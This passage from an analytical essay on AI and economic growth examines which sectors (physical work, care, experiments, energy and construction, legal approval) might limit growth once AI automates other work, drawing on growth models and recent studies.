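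Trammell proposes directly measuring how many AI agents can usefully work on a problem at once. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The limit would be the group size beyond which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and better coordination tools should raise it.

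## Whether AI can automate the sectors that bind

Growth can keep accelerating only if machines eventually take over nearly all the work that limits output. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether and how soon AI will do this. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade.

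The usual candidates for the last binding sector are physical work, care, experiments, energy and construction, and legal or organisational approval. They could hold growth back for different reasons. Engineers may be unable to build a robot that rewires old houses, while patients might refuse a nursing robot, or a regulator might forbid it, even if it works well.

### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

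Not all the work that people keep doing will limit growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when the amount of that work grows or its value rises without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value levels off. Restrepo suggests food, energy, logistics, science and national security as bottlenecks. The arts, hospitality, design and judging court cases might be supplementary.

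Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than Jones and Tonetti's definition of a weak link. In a CES economy, the value of a fixed input keeps rising as output grows, even when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1. All work in such an economy is therefore a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people will pay for it. For example, people might pay ten times today's price to hear a live string quartet, but never a thousand times.

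Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all bottleneck work if AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power and total computing power grows without limit. Suppose people do all the nursing and machines do everything else. As other goods become abundant, an extra hour of nursing becomes more valuable. A machine can provide that hour with a finite amount of computing power, so using machines for nursing eventually becomes worthwhile. People may continue to work as nurses, but their number no longer limits output. Their wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

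If machines also do the research, output eventually grows at

g = g_Q · (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Restrepo concludes that AI can produce sustained exponential growth without a singularity. That growth could still be very fast. With β at 3.1, which matches the returns to research of 0.32 that Davidson and colleagues use for most of the economy, computing growth of 30 percent a year gives output growth of about 40 percent.

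The model has no singularity because it assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate, however rich the economy becomes. If the economy instead spent a constant share of output on computing, growth would be hyperbolic, with e equal to 1/β, or about 0.32. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, ask economists to model how the economy produces computing power, because growth in computing power might slow and delay the transition.

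A finite cost can also remain too high for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that for many of these tasks, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Physical work

Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires. Bara (2025) objects in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that physical work may need vastly more computing power than office work, and that some of it may be impossible to automate. If even one task that can't be automated is a bottleneck, Restrepo's theorem no longer applies.

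Bara illustrates the objection with an economy in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. Machines can take over the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after 92. But Bara assumes that computing power grows by only 22 percent a year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been multiplying by 2.5 each year.

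The example also treats an estimate of the world's computing power per second as a yearly figure, which understates computing power by a factor of about 30 million. On the other hand, it includes only half a million workers. The table recalculates the wait for physical work, using 3 billion workers in the last row.

| Assumptions | Computing grows 22% a year | Computing grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
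| As published | 92 years | 20 years |
| Computing power corrected | 6 years | 1 year |
| Computing power corrected, 3 billion workers | 49 years | 11 years |

These figures show that if computing grows rapidly, a task that takes a large but finite amount of it to automate would not stay out of reach for long. They are not forecasts, because they leave out the time needed to invent and build the robots. Bara's objection therefore depends mainly on whether some physical tasks are impossible for machines. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the human brain runs on little energy and data, so human-level performance is possible in principle with little of either. This makes it hard to argue that physical tasks would require infinite computing, though engineers still have to build hands as capable as ours.

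Even if people always had to do the physical work, the effect on growth would depend on σ. Bara sets σ between cognitive and physical work at 1 and gives each half of total spending. If computing grows 22 percent a year, output then grows by about 10 percent a year without any physical automation. If σ were 0.3, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which physical workers improve.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the slow automation of physical work one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, but they think it is unlikely to prevent such growth. They estimate that full automation would come at most 30 to 40 years after AI first noticeably affects growth. Because the last tasks are the most valuable to automate, growth could still become extremely fast near the end of that period.

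Self-driving cars are the main evidence from 2026 on whether AI can automate physical work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes them as safer than human drivers, so machines can now do at least one demanding physical job among the public. But a self-driving car doesn't need hands, and roads are far more uniform than the insides of old buildings, so success at driving is weak evidence that robots will soon do a plumber's work.

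Builders may not need robots that can do everything a plumber does. They could make whole bathrooms in a factory, where every pipe is in the same place, and leave only the final connections to people. Repairs to old houses would remain difficult to automate, but the economy could still add new buildings.

### Care and other work where people want a person

Some services may lose their value if a machine provides them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people watch partly to see human beings struggle and achieve. More computing power would not make a robot's victory a substitute. Charles Jones likewise thinks people may choose to keep the arts, music and sport as human activities.

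Restrepo doubts that people will keep preferring human caregivers. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly, is always available and never gets tired. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. In his model, enough computing power can compensate for whatever a machine lacks.

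That argument is more convincing for medical diagnosis than for companionship. Parents who take a child to a doctor want the child to recover, and many would accept any safe method. A lonely person may want the attention of someone who could have chosen to be elsewhere, which skill cannot replace.

Radiology is the usual example of a medical job that outlasted predictions of its end. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In February 2026, Jones noted that radiologists were more numerous and better paid than before. Jones attributes this to weak links, since radiologists do more than read scans and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable.

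The continued growth in radiologist employment suggests that AI was still doing much less than three quarters of the job, or that demand for scans had grown enormously. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly, each radiologist could handle four times as many patients, so employment would rise only if demand more than quadrupled. The growth therefore does not show that patients insist on a human radiologist.

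A lasting preference for having people do some tasks would not necessarily stop growth either. Thompson and colleagues show that output can grow forever even if some tasks are never automated, as long as the tasks left to people have a limited value. For example, human sport could stay popular for centuries while the rest of the economy grew.

### Experiments that take time

Research is a more serious candidate because it drives the strongest feedback in the growth models. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. About two thirds of research spending currently goes to people.

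Jones usually sets σ between research tasks at 0.5. This matches the median estimate from Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor's 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared teams with different members, so it did not directly test how well machines replace people.

The table shows how much faster research would go if AI became infinitely productive at various tasks.

| What AI does infinitely well | Research speeds up |
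|---|---|
| Half of the work machines now do | 1.44-fold |
| All the work machines now do | 2.25-fold |
| All machine work and a quarter of human tasks | 4-fold |
| All machine work and 90 percent of human tasks | 225-fold |

These multiples follow the same formula as the economy-wide gains when workers can move, because the laboratory shifts its money to the tasks that remain. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at them. If it took over 80 percent, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now.

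Suppose experiments take up a sixth of a laboratory's budget and everything else becomes free. Under the formula, research speeds up 36-fold if the laboratory can spend the savings on more experiments. If it cannot buy more, for example because it depends on one particle accelerator, research speeds up only sixfold.

A limit on how quickly a process can be completed has a different effect from a limit on how many can run at once. Suppose every new drug needs an eight-year trial, and AI raises the number of promising drugs tenfold. If hospitals can run ten times as many trials at once, approvals also rise tenfold, eight years later. If they cannot recruit more patients, approvals do not rise, although AI might still pick better drugs to test. If each drug has to build on the results of the previous trial, only five rounds of trials fit into 40 years.

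AI can reduce the need for experiments by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew conclusions from the results. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

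This is direct evidence against the view that people must always decide what to try next. Charles Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices while people choose which matrix to invert. AI is starting to make that kind of choice. In AI research, where experiments are themselves computations, a 2.3-fold gain works like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Better choices could also avoid failed drug trials, but they would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

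Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This is compatible with Jaffe and Sherburn's result, because they tested the choice of experiments within a given task, while a paper also requires finding a worthwhile question and judging whether the answer matters. The rejections show that AI had not automated the whole process, but they are weak evidence about how long that will take, because efficiency is doubling every few months.

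Benjamin Jones expects AI's effect on research progress to vary by field. Very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work. In drug development and particle physics, the need for experiments could keep the gains modest, so very rapid progress in software would not imply similar progress in medicine.

### Energy, construction and chips

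AI that can do every task still needs chips and electricity. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres' electricity use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting that growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, so some projects will not go ahead.

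So far, these limits have not prevented rapid growth in what AI can do with the available power. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the number of AI agents that all the chips sold to date could run rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at running agents. Epoch expects this pace to slow. Growth in the computing power of new chips had already fallen from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

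The IEA's projection implies that data centres' electricity use will grow about 15 percent a year. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would rise about 39-fold in four years. Unless AI takes a much larger share of data centres' electricity, chips would have to become many times more efficient. Thompson and colleagues doubt that such gains can continue for long. They note that ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year around 2000 but only 8 percent a year by the early 2010s. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

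Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the world is far from running out of energy or space. Built-up land covers only about 1.5 percent of the habitable area, which leaves room for much more construction. They also consider how quickly an economy can add factories and power plants. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent. Explosive growth, at 30 percent a year, would be twice that peak, with AI helping to plan and build.

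The grid delays of 2026 are therefore better evidence about the next few years than about ultimate limits. They come partly from a shortage of equipment, which factories can make more of, and partly from the time it takes to build. djbinder's calculations for an economy where machines do all the work suggest that electricity output could double in two to seven years, depending on working hours, investment and delays. But the robots that would build the power plants do not yet exist, so energy and construction may stay bottlenecks for as long as physical work remains one.

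### Approval and organisation

People can also keep doing a task that machines can do. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They note that self-driving cars still meet resistance despite their safety record, and that some places ban legal advice from AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but not beyond human control.

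*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the think tank EIG, argues that new ideas will keep facing barriers to implementation. It notes that economic models usually predict faster growth when there are more researchers, but that the world has already added a great many researchers.

A legal requirement can limit automation more firmly than a technical obstacle. If the law requires a human judge to decide every case, cheaper computing will never automate the decision. Restrepo's argument then works only through politics, as the growing cost of the requirement gives people a reason to repeal it.

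Erdil and Besiroglu expect that pressure to be strong, because AI could raise output many times over and bring military advantages. They compare AI more to nuclear weapons, which spread despite attempts at control, than to nuclear power, which regulation held back. They also point to England's attempt to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

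Those bans tried to keep a technology from other countries, whereas many limits on AI would restrict its use at home. Limits on domestic use are harder to evade, because a hospital replacing its doctors is harder to hide than a smuggler carrying a blueprint abroad. The comparison is therefore better evidence that some country will adopt AI widely than that every country will. But if one large economy removed its restrictions and grew much faster, the others would face strong pressure to follow.

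Firms may also keep people in charge because they do not trust AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where a quarter of tasks still need people because AI systems are unreliable or developers deliberately limit their independence. They find it plausible that this would prevent explosive growth if σ is one third. Output could then rise at most eightfold, even if everyone moved to the remaining tasks. An eightfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 11 percent a year.

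Kapoor and colleagues do not treat any of these limits as fixed. They agree that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, may determine how quickly AI improves medicine, but say analysis should start there. They then ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing, or whether regulators could organise trials differently. Their position therefore allows for faster growth if institutions change, but they give no fixed date for that change.

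### Whether essential work stays essential

The bottleneck formulas treat the list of tasks and their importance as fixed, but people can change both. They can buy less of something that becomes expensive, as they did with hand-made furniture, or reach the same goal in another way.

If work that only people can do receives 5 percent of spending and its amount never grows, output can rise at most 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. This limit disappears if nobody will ever pay more than ten times today's price for the work. If the rest of the economy then grows a hundredfold, spending on human work rises at most tenfold, and its share falls to about half a percent.

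Past spending offers some support for the first case. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that as people get richer, they shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment, where human work has been hard to replace.

But people buy health and education, and the human tasks within them can change. A hospital's share of spending can grow while its nurses' share shrinks, if better drugs keep patients out of hospital beds. Spending on broad sectors is therefore weak evidence that any particular task will stay essential. Thompson and colleagues add that some people may want to keep working because work lets them create or learn. Such work need not limit growth, since machines can produce the same goods alongside people.

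Redesign has limits too. A sector can drop a task only if the alternative delivers what people need, and the alternative may create a new bottleneck. For example, factory-made bathrooms need lorries and cranes, and simulated drug trials need data from real patients. Work that seems supplementary now might also become a bottleneck if the economy grew a thousandfold. Restrepo suggests that judging may be supplementary, but an economy that large would presumably have many more disputes, and slow courts could hold up investment.

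### How likely broad automation is

Charles Jones and the more optimistic forecasters agree about much of the long run. Jones writes that AI and advanced robots may eventually do every task a person can, and that growth may well accelerate, though slowly because of weak links. Steady American growth over 150 years supports this caution, but we can't infer from it how quickly machines will take over the tasks that earlier technologies left to people.

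Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. They report that Davidson earlier gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Part of their case is that AI workers could be cheap. They calculate that enough computing power to match one worker would cost about $15,000, based on estimates of how much computation the brain does. At that price, investing a fifth of output would be enough for the economy to grow 30 percent a year, even without further technical progress.

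The result depends heavily on that cost. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling chip prices to close such a gap within 10 to 20 years. Their basic calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, so it applies best to work that needs only a computer.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and judge the main ones, including regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation, unlikely to prevent it. Even if each of the nine had only an independent 10 percent chance of being decisive, the chance that none was would be 39 percent. But they point out that several of the objections depend on the same thing, how easily one task can replace another (σ). A high σ would weaken these objections together, while under a low σ one unautomated task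 in care, construction or the courts could hold back the rest.
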